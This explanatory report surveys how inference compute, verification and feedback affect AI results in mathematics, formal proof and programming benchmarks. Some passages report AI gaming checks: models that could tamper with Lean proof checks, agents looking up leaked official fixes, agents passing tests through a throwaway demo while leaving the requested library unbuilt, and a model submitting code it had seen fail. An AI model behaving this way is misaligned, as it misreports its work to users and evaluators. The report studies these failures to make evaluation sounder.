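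A model that reads and judges each answer can in principle do better than a vote. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to produce and to judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The judges recognised right answers less often on hard problems, and they missed more errors when a stronger model had made them. Sometimes neither GPT-4o nor a much smaller model helped as a judge. This limits what model judges can add, because people most want to spend extra compute on hard problems and strong models. In better conditions, judges can help a good deal. Using GPT-4o to filter answers removed three quarters of the difference between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 27-billion-parameter version.

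More recent verifiers run their own tests. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a model in several roles to list what a task requires, run checks on the finished work, and record the evidence. They used it to choose among five existing attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks. In 53 of the tasks, the attempts all passed or all failed, so the choice made no difference. In the other 36, the system picked a passing attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for the same model when it scored transcripts without running anything. The best published result for transcript scoring, which used a different model, was about 28.

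That is much closer to the ceiling than anything Brown and colleagues had in 2024. The 30 is slightly too high, because a task counted as a success if a passing attempt was among those tied for first place. The system also found incorrect attempts that had passed the benchmark's own tests, so answers counted as correct in such comparisons are not always correct. Because checking takes many tokens, a growing share of inference compute may go into verification instead of generation.

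### What happens when a model learns that it was wrong

The AISI study directly tests the effect of feedback by comparing runs with and without it. With feedback, the model learned whether each answer was right or wrong, except on HealthBench, where it received a partial score. Without feedback, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. In both kinds of run, the model could keep submitting and received the same encouragement to refine its answer or try something different. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose from the first submission to the best later result.

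| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Difference | Significant effect on final success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 15.9 | Yes |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 4.0 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3.0 | No |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 2.2 | No |

If the checking explanation is right, outside feedback should help most when a model can't test its own work. Humanity's Last Exam fits this prediction well, because the model has no tools there and, without feedback, settles on an answer and repeats it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the model can run code and look at the results, so outside feedback helps less.

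The other benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Feedback had a significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro, even though models can run code there too. It made little difference on HealthBench, where models have no tools. This is plausibly because a model can't tell from a middling score which of the physicians' criteria it missed, so it may not know how to improve its answer.

The non-significant results are also only weak evidence that feedback has no effect. The difference on TerminalBench is larger than the significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, and FrontierMath has only twelve problems, too few to conclude that feedback doesn't matter in mathematics.

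A more basic limit of this test is that both groups got credit for their best submission, so neither had to identify which of its answers was right. The comparison therefore measures only whether feedback keeps a model searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, part of that search may be elimination, since a question with a few plausible answers becomes much easier once the model knows which ones are wrong. Outside a test, someone asking an expert question rarely has the correct answer to check the model's answer against.

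A side analysis by McFadyen and colleagues comes closer to testing selection. When they stopped crediting models with their best answer in the runs without feedback, HealthBench results fell the most, because models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro results did not fall, because models that found a correct fix kept it. The explanation predicts this difference, since SWE-Bench Pro has tests and HealthBench does not.

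### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

Factual questions are a hard case for the explanation. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a clear one. They invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. At every stage, they asked the models to give the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to give them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to judge answers faded more slowly than their ability to give them, which collapsed.

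Large commercial models show the same pattern. Davidson and his co-authors asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answers for the least documented events. They could recognise but not produce the answers for somewhat better documented events, and they could do both for well documented ones.

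Longer reasoning improves recall little in practice, mainly because the weights may not hold enough information to reconstruct the answer. A model that can recognise facts it can't produce could propose candidates until one looked right, but when right candidates are rare, even a fairly accurate checker accepts mostly wrong ones. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of naming a closing price exactly, and accepts 80% of right prices and 20% of wrong ones. It would score 80% on a balanced true-or-false test, but if it generated prices and kept those it accepted, only about one in 2,500 of them would be right.

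This also explains why the two papers disagree. Davidson and colleagues mostly measure how well a model judges a candidate answer that someone else supplies, when right and wrong answers are equally common. Song and colleagues measure how much a model improves by filtering its own guesses. A model can judge supplied answers well and still gain nothing from filtering its own.

Recognition should be more useful when the list of candidates is short. If the answer is one of the twelve months, the same model could raise its accuracy from 8% with blind guessing to 27% with filtering. A search engine can also shorten the list by supplying a few candidates that are much more likely to be right than the model's own guesses.

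Even then, a checker can miss plausible wrong answers. When the researchers retrained their models on a changed fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the outdated one as correct when used as checkers.

### Combining attempts instead of choosing one

Instead of picking the best of several attempts, a model can read them all and write a new answer, taking a useful step from one and a document from another. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested this in subjects with and without convenient checkers. It first measured the headroom, which is the difference between the success rate of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of eight is right. It then measured how much of that headroom the combined answer recovered.

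Combining attempts recovered an average of 48% of the headroom in structured reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, and 57% in knowledge questions where the model could search for evidence. It recovered 21% in medical reasoning without tools, where the headroom was about as large. At these rates, a model that gets half of its single attempts right and has a 70% chance of at least one success in eight would score about 60%, 61% and 54% respectively after combining its attempts.

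According to the study, attempts at a proof or a search often contain different parts of the same answer, so the model can combine them into a complete one. Attempts at a diagnosis tend to be competing interpretations, and the model still has to decide which is right. Giving the model tools improved its medical answers but did little to make combining them worthwhile.

Extra compute helped even on several tasks that had no ready-made verifier, because the attempts complemented each other. On HealthBench, ten separate attempts were much more likely than one to include a good reply, so the models lacked a way to choose or merge their replies.

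### Gains that don't need a checker

The generation–verification gap explains parallel scaling well. It shows why the same hundred attempts can be extremely valuable with a proof checker but nearly useless with a vote, and why an imperfect checker limits performance more on harder problems. It explains the scaling of a single long attempt less well.

Reasoning models did far better than conventional ones on the travelling salesman problem, even though checking that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. Writing out the working also helps with arithmetic, simply by letting the model keep track of the steps. A model may check its work along the way, but its final score doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from calculating.

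Training could also explain why extra compute helps more on tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, so models get the most practice at using long reasoning in mathematics and code. These subjects could therefore show the largest gains even if checking played no part when the model answered a question. Testing models on tasks that are easy to check but rare in training could separate the two explanations. If checkability at the time of use is what matters, extra compute should help a lot on those tasks too.

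The sudoku experiment is a small piece of evidence that models aren't always better at checking answers that are easier to check. The smaller models could filter their own answers to mathematics problems but not to sudoku, even though sudoku is easier to check. Song and colleagues suspect this is because the training data included many examples of mathematics being checked and very little sudoku.

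## How much do competition mathematics and formal proof depend on inference compute?

Moving gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort improved its results in competition mathematics more than in any other subject. How long such gains continue with more compute depends on the problem. The best models now need about 10,000 tokens for a hard school competition problem, while a proof of an open research problem can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens and take most of a day.

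### What the extra tokens do

Suppose a model has to find every positive whole number *n* for which *n*² + 20*n* + 11 is a perfect square. It might begin by trying cases: *n* = 1 gives 32, *n* = 2 gives 55 and *n* = 3 gives 80, none of which is a square. It could then drop that approach and rewrite the expression as (*n* + 10)² − 89. If this equals *m*², then

(*n* + 10 − *m*) × (*n* + 10 + *m*) = 89

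Because 89 is prime, the two factors must be 1 and 89. That makes *n* + 10 equal to 45, so *n* is 35. The model can then check that 35² + 20 × 35 + 11 is 1,936, which is 44².

The model used some of those tokens on an approach that failed and some on checking an answer that was already right. These two uses can take up most of the text on harder problems. OpenAI says o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the current one isn't working.

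A model that has to answer at once can do little of this. It computes each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive dependent steps the model can complete in one pass. In the example, the factors depend on the rewritten expression, and *n* depends on the factors. Once the model has written a result down, it can start its next pass from that result and use every layer again. It can then complete a much longer derivation than one pass allows, provided that each step fits into a single pass.

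### Mathematics with no written working

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, without any working, and 91% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Most of the problems came from American middle-school contests.

Even tokens without useful content helped a little. The score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 before the answer, and repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. In the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots did not help older models. Filler lets a newer model do more computation in parallel, but it can't increase the number of sequential steps that the model's layers allow. Written working added about 45 points and filler only six, so most of the benefit comes from the content of what the model writes.

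With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a good school competitor three to four minutes. The model itself estimated those times, so they are rough. The result still suggests that, without written reasoning, the model could do a lot of routine school mathematics but very little that requires a long derivation.

Tests that cap inference compute need unfamiliar problems. On past AIME papers and other well-known sets, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of the problems right without any working, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. It had probably memorised many of the answers, which a model can still recall when its inference compute is capped.

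The newest models may need to write down less of their reasoning. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, which suggests that it still has to write much of that reasoning down.

### Competition problems at different effort settings

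The AIME has 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. In OpenAI's 2024 plot of o1's results on this exam, each equal gain in score took several times as much compute as the one before. Adding separate attempts also took a lot of compute for the gain it produced. Choosing among 1,000 attempts, instead of making just one, raised the score by fewer than three problems.

By April 2026 the AIME could barely distinguish the best models. Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 98.1%, at an average of about 10,700 tokens per problem, and lists several other models above 96%. Memorization may explain part of these scores, since past papers are public, but a model no longer needs a thousand attempts to do well on the exam.

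Scores on more recent and harder competitions still differ between effort settings. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the 2026 model card of an open-weight model, gives scores for that model and its smaller sibling, V4 Flash, with thinking switched off and at two levels of effort. The HMMT scores are for the February 2026 edition of a school competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad-style problems with short answers, and Apex contains competition problems that earlier models had mostly failed.

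| Test | Flash, off | Flash, High | Flash, Max | Pro, off | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 41.9% | 85.1% | 88.4% | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Apex | 1.0% | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

On the first two tests, turning thinking on adds 43 to 62 points, and going from High to Max adds only one to three. On Apex, going from High to Max adds 14 points for Flash and 11 for Pro. Flash at Max also beats Pro, the larger model, at High there, so on these problems extra reasoning more than made up for the difference in size.

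With thinking off, a model can still write out steps in its visible answer, so the scores in this column don't measure how well it does mathematics without any working. That may be why Flash does better than Pro in this mode, if Flash tends to write longer answers. The settings differ in training as well as in budget. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on these models, Max mode combines a longer context with a weaker penalty on length during reinforcement learning, so letting High mode run for longer might not give the same improvement.

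Longer attempts are often less accurate than shorter ones at the same problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long attempts by eight open models on three AIME papers and a set of science questions. On the easier half of the questions, all eight models were more accurate in their shorter attempts. On the harder half, long attempts were more accurate than short ones for Qwen3-32B (45% against 22%) and gpt-oss-120b (53% against 48%), but less accurate for DeepSeek R1 (48% against 61%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how developers trained them.

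This doesn't mean that R1 would do better with a smaller budget. A model tends to write more when it is stuck, so a long attempt can result from difficulty with the question rather than cause it. R1's long attempts at hard questions were right nearly half the time, and a cap that cut them off would lose those answers.

### Olympiad proofs without a proof checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires complete written arguments, so guessing the right final answer earns little credit. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and compared several ways of using more compute. Human experts accepted a solution only if the whole argument was valid.

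In the simplest set-up, the model wrote one solution. In others it voted among 15 solutions or repeatedly revised a single one. The most elaborate method had three rounds, in each of which the model wrote five solutions and a judge, either Gemini itself or a human expert, picked the best. The model saw that solution and a weaker one before it wrote the next five.

The researchers left problem 2 out of the vote because it requires a proof and has no final answer to count. The last column therefore shows every result recalculated for the other five problems.

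| Method | Correct trials | Success rate | Without problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 8 of 30 | 26.7% | 32% |
| Vote among 15 | 12 of 25 | 48% | 48% |
| Repeated revision | 16 of 30 | 53.3% | 56% |
| Three rounds, model as judge | 18 of 30 | 60% | 64% |
| Three rounds, human judge | 21 of 30 | 70% | 72% |

The sample is tiny, with only five trials per method on each problem, and five trials on one problem provide much less information than one trial on each of five problems. Repeated revision and the method with a model as judge differ by only two trials, which is too few to favor either. The gap between a single solution and the methods that use more compute is large enough to take seriously, at least for this model on these problems.

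The model solved problem 4 in four of five trials even with single solutions. No method solved problem 6 in any trial, even with a human judge. Nearly all of the gain came from problems between these two in difficulty. The extra ten points with a human judge depended partly on that person's expertise, so 60% better reflects what inference compute alone achieved.

Voting lowered accuracy on problem 3. The right answer is 4, but Gemini answered 2 more often than 4, so larger votes settled on 2 more reliably. Yu and colleagues prove that when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, the chance of a correct result falls towards zero as the number of votes grows. They also set the model's randomness very low, which makes its attempts resemble one another. Voting might have done better with more varied attempts.

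In separate tests on problems 1, 3 and 5, the researchers allowed longer reasoning, more votes or more revisions, one method at a time. With each method, accuracy rose at small budgets and soon levelled off. Combining several attempts with several rounds raised it further, to 73%. The same methods gave smaller gains on the six problems of the 2022 Chinese Physics Olympiad, where the success rate rose from 53% for single solutions to 63% with the model as judge.

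### Proofs that a computer can check

In a formal proof, both the statement and the argument are computer code, and a program checks every step. Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A typical attempt runs as follows:

1. A person, or a model under human review, translates the statement into Lean.
2. The model writes a proof, using results from Mathlib, Lean's large library of known mathematics.
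3. Lean accepts the proof or returns an error with the place where it failed and what remains to prove.
4. The model repairs the faulty step, proves a smaller result that it needs, or tries another route. It then goes back to Lean, until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

A sound checker never accepts a wrong proof, so extra attempts don't produce the false successes that limit weaker verifiers. The model can keep trying until its compute budget runs out, and the checker returns a specific error for each failed attempt that the model can use in the next one.

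The model must not be able to tamper with the check, though. It could prove a statement that merely resembles the right one, redefine a term to make the claim trivial, or assume the result. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test on open problems, guards against this with a separate program called Comparator. It requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof in an environment the model can't reach.

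The early provers relied heavily on inference compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof contributed to a silver-medal score at the 2024 IMO, but it needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, proved 82.4% of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level problems, with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts, or 256 times as many.

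DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used repeated sampling to solve 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a hard competition for North American undergraduates. Three months later, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved more than half of the benchmark. It was a better prover and made better use of the proof checker, Lean, by revising its proofs in response to Lean's messages. It also built its proofs up from smaller results.

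Both systems are now well behind newer ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition. The model reasoned in ordinary mathematical language and used formal verification to find gaps in its arguments, with what the report calls "substantial compute scaling". DeepSeek treats this as a frontier set-up and tests ordinary use separately, with eight attempts per problem and few tools. The perfect score is therefore evidence of what the model can do with a lot of compute, but a poor guide to how it performs with much less.

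### FrontierMath within a million tokens

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has 43 problems, and the hardest questions in the benchmark can take a specialist several days. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model doesn't have to write a proof. Under the current version's rules, set out in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python and has a hard limit of one million tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. It must submit an answer at 660,000 tokens.

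Under these rules, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, or 97.6%. It did so at medium effort, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which uses Epoch's data. GPT-6.1 Sol later solved every problem at maximum effort. GPT-5 Pro, a high-compute model from October 2025, scored 19.5% on the same corrected problems. Better models account for most of the rise since then, because the limit was a million tokens throughout.

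The gain of about 12 points that McFadyen and colleagues found between one and ten million tokens came from older models. A model that scores 97.6% within a million tokens can gain at most another 2.4 points on these problems.

Gains from repeated runs on FrontierMath also seem to plateau. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once grew ever more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. Adding every run of every other model brought the share to 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that it would stay below 70% even if all the models were run indefinitely.

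Newer models have since scored far above that level, and some of the apparent ceiling may have come from errors in the answer key, which more inference compute cannot overcome. In June 2026 Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Digital Applied (2026) found that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% before the revision to 72.5% after it, with no change to the model.

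### What it costs to settle an open problem

AI systems have begun to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane (Adamczewski and Bloom). Developers often publish too little for others to work out how much compute such results took. Even if they published the running time, the compute could differ a thousandfold depending on how many copies of the model were working.

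With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. One is that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart; the previous record was 240. OpenAI released the proofs with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so readers can't tell how much text the model wrote in full. Adamczewski and Bloom object more generally that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used.

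Their benchmark is the best available remedy. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions. Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

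GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. Four other models settled none on the same budget: OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most six million output tokens, and fewer once the cost of input tokens is included.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra make many more attempts, some with larger budgets. The table covers every success, including those in the original run.

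| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Most expensive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, 5 hours | $271, 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, 8 hours | $249, 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363, 20 hours | The same |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, 27 hours | $1,384, 84 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617, 41 hours | The same |

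Each problem's cheapest success gives a measured minimum for the compute it needs, though further attempts might lower that minimum. A cap of $100 would have left two of the six successes on problem 74 and none on the other problems. A cap of $300 would have added problem 126, and $1,000 would have been enough to solve all five. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős had posed by 1931, during the original run because the software was using an older model's lower prices and let it overspend. The disproof cost $405 at the true prices, which exceeded the spending cap, so it didn't count towards the benchmark score.

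Luck also matters. The same model's most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as its cheapest. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so a single run could easily have missed them.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and settled two problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much, and settled five. This isn't a proper scaling curve, because the additional attempts varied in both budget and set-up. GPT-6 Astra made two to five full attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. These problems may need far more compute than the researchers used, or the model may be unable to solve them with any amount.

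Some of the money also went on translating arguments into Lean. A model that finds a correct argument may still have to rebuild standard results that Mathlib lacks, which can cost more than the argument itself. The prices in the table are for proofs that Lean accepts, and finding the underlying ideas may have cost much less.

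## How much does programming with automatic tests depend on inference compute?

Automatic tests check a program roughly as Lean checks a proof. They use little compute and immediately show whether something is wrong. Unlike Lean, they check only the cases someone wrote down, so extra inference compute helps most when the problem is hard and the tests are thorough. This pattern holds for tasks a skilled person could finish within hours. Projects that take days also require other abilities, such as keeping track of a long job.

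### Write, run, read, revise

An agent writing code follows much the same loop as one proving a theorem in Lean. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the output and revises the code until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The output may be an error message, the line that failed or the value the program returned.

Suppose a function should return the median of a list, but a test shows that it returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The function mishandles lists of even length, which the model could also have noticed by thinking for longer. Now suppose the next run fails because the project uses an old version of a library, in which one command has a different name. The model can't work out by reasoning which version is installed on that computer, but it can get this information by running a single command, which takes perhaps a hundred tokens.

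A few rounds of revision usually bring most of the benefit. McFadyen and colleagues found that when models learned whether each submission was right, 90% of the gain from resubmitting came within three submissions on SWE-Bench Pro and five on TerminalBench. Without that feedback, it took 14 submissions to get 90% of the gain on TerminalBench. The models could also run their own tests between submissions, so the number of revisions was higher than the number of submissions.

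The model has to reread a longer transcript in each round. Sun and colleagues compared effort settings on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting. From low to extra-high effort, the average number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the cost increase.

Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save compute either. GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model in the same series, averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it could solve both ways, so running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

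### Competitive programming

In a programming contest, a program must pass hidden tests within a time limit. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), two early AI systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode and its successor, wrote up to a million programs per problem, and a procedure designed by researchers picked ten to submit.

OpenAI took a similar approach at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI splits each problem into subtasks that earn points separately and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs and ranked the groups using tests and a trained scoring model.

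The system scored 213 points out of 600, while 50 randomly chosen submissions would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without any selection, just above the gold-medal threshold. So it had often written good programs that its selection method failed to pick.

A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions each and without the elaborate selection. OpenAI still used a lot of parallel scaling, drawing 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute. o3 had also learned to check its own programs as it reasoned. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. But o3 had more training than o1-ioi, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this checking.

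Hand-built selection has remained useful for open-weight models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI by generating many programs and grouping them, as described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) added feedback between rounds. In each of five rounds, their model wrote up to 200 programs per problem and submitted ten. Each later round started from the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs.

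On the 2025 IOI problems, a single program from the larger of their two models scored 304 points on average. The full method scored 344 after one round and 502 after five, above the gold threshold of 438. The method helped much less on the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university contest where submissions either pass or fail. The average rose from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12 and stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model less information than subtask scores. This is plausible, though the remaining ICPC problems may have been too hard for the model.

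At the 2026 IOI, a version of this system scored 535 points under the contest's time and submission limits, compared with 498 for the best human contestant. It could write up to 1,800 programs per problem. It averaged about 84,000 tokens per program on the previous year's problems, and at that rate 1,800 programs would take roughly 150 million tokens.

To write so many programs in time, the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59% to 53% of the available points. They also raised the number of programs in the final round from 200 to 1,000, which may not have been worth the compute. Five later runs of the standard method, with 200 programs in every round, scored between 495 and 546.

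### Effort settings in repair and terminal work

The scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* seem to show that contest problems need far more reasoning than other programming.

| Test | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 52.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
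| TerminalBench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

However, turning thinking off restricted the model more on the contest problems, where it left about 8,000 tokens for the problem and its answer together. On the other three tests, the model could still take up to 500 steps, reading files and running tests. Software repair may therefore depend on inference compute much more than the small gains in the table suggest.

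Leaked answers distort the SWE-Bench Pro results in the other direction, making effort look more useful than it is, because models look up the official fix more often at higher effort. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, seven of which have a low setting. On 44 tasks with the original files, these seven gained an average of 29 points between low effort and the highest setting tested, but only 11 points on the same tasks without the official fix.

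The results for single models are much less reliable, because each task ran only once per setting. They range from a loss of 7 points (only three tasks) for Claude Sonnet 5 to a gain of 30 points for Inkling, an open-weight model. Any run that cost more than $5 also counted as a failure, which puts high effort at a disadvantage. On TerminalBench 2.1, the same seven models gained about 10 points on average.

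Effort made a larger difference on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer software tasks. With two attempts per task, GPT-5.6-luna solved 2.8% of them at low effort and 70.6% at extra-high effort, so a second low-effort attempt did not make up for the lower effort. For the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 59.6% and 79.9%, and the average cost per task rose from $1.69 to $6.04.

More effort can also improve parts of a program without completing it. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash fully completed 7 of 47 game-building tasks at low effort (about 38,000 reasoning tokens per task), 19 at high effort (about 138,000) and 18 at maximum effort (about 189,000). It still passed the largest share of individual checks at maximum effort.

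Some tasks leave no room for improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five effort settings. On one of them, the cost rose from $1.00 at low effort to $4.37 at extra-high. The score on the other was initially 29 out of 31, but the researchers found that faults in their own tests had caused both missing points. TerminalBench may soon leave no room for improvement either, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 90.6% on version 2.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

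Reliable tests also make it possible to use more compute only where it is needed. Sun and colleagues calculated the effect of starting a model at its lowest reasoning setting and trying again at its highest only if it failed the tests. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6-sol would succeed 88.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% when always using the highest setting, and the cost would be 17% lower. Some of the improvement in success rate comes from having a second attempt.

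### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Most bug reports come without a test, so a repair system often writes one from the report and then tries to pass it. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 449 real repair tasks in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the test the model had written, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the project's own tests, which the model had not seen.

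Ahmed and colleagues then gave the model up to 15 rounds of revision on the other 220 tasks. Another 22 repairs passed the model's test, but 14 of them were wrong. Some of the other eight were no better than the original repair, and the number of correct repairs rose by only five.

One of these bugs made Django, a toolkit for building websites, display stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The revised fix corrected the example in the bug report and passed the model's test. But when the data could not be converted to the standard format, the fix displayed a placeholder instead of the original value, which the project's tests required.

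The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem. According to *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. In one experiment, all 55 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the model never revised them. Five failed the hidden tests, and a larger budget for revision would not have helped.

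Tests that agents write can be almost useless as a check on their own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) follows agents as they add features to a program in stages. Work that passed the agent's own tests at the end of a stage also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. These figures imply that about 77% of the correct work and 70% of the faulty work passed the agents' tests.

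Even a benchmark's official tests can miss serious errors. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, by Sun and colleagues, examined a terminal task that asked for a fast program to find a matrix's eigenvector, a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks things. One program passed the official tests, which checked its answers on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of extremely different sizes, for which rounding errors made the answer wrong. The model that wrote the program had seen a similar failure in its own tests but submitted the code anyway.

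Spending more compute on checking can recover some of these losses. An agent completed 73 of 87 terminal tasks when the same verifier checked its claims during the work, compared with 63 without the verifier. The runs with the verifier took about ten times as long.

### Design and maintainability

A contest program only has to pass the hidden tests. Code in a real project also has to fit the existing design and be easy to change later, qualities that tests rarely measure.

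*Building to the Test* (2026) shows that agents can score well on tests without building what the user wanted. The researchers asked agents for a reusable software library and gave only some of them access to the tests. Those without access built incomplete libraries, while those with access passed the tests by writing the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Further rounds of testing would have given the agents that passed little reason to build the library.

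Asking a model to think about alternative designs doesn't necessarily help either. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, told models to develop several approaches to small coding tasks and implement the best one. The models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens, but their success rate showed no credible improvement, going from 96.5% to 95.2%. On the easier tasks, they also made unrequested changes about three times as often. But few of the tasks involved a real choice of architecture, where comparing designs may be more useful. There is little direct evidence on whether extra inference compute makes code easier to maintain.

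### What a tight cap leaves

A tight limit on inference compute reduces success least on short, familiar functions. The 96.5% success rate in the study by Weinberger and Hozez came from ordinary instructions that didn't ask for extra reasoning. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 5 on five small tasks, software that adjusted the model's effort cut the average cost by 75%, and all 15 runs still passed.

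Telling agents to do less is riskier when a task is ambiguous, even if the task is small. When Weinberger and Hozez told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop, three of five runs on an ambiguous task failed the hidden tests. The agents had not opened the project file that contained the missing requirements. With ordinary instructions, none of the five runs failed.

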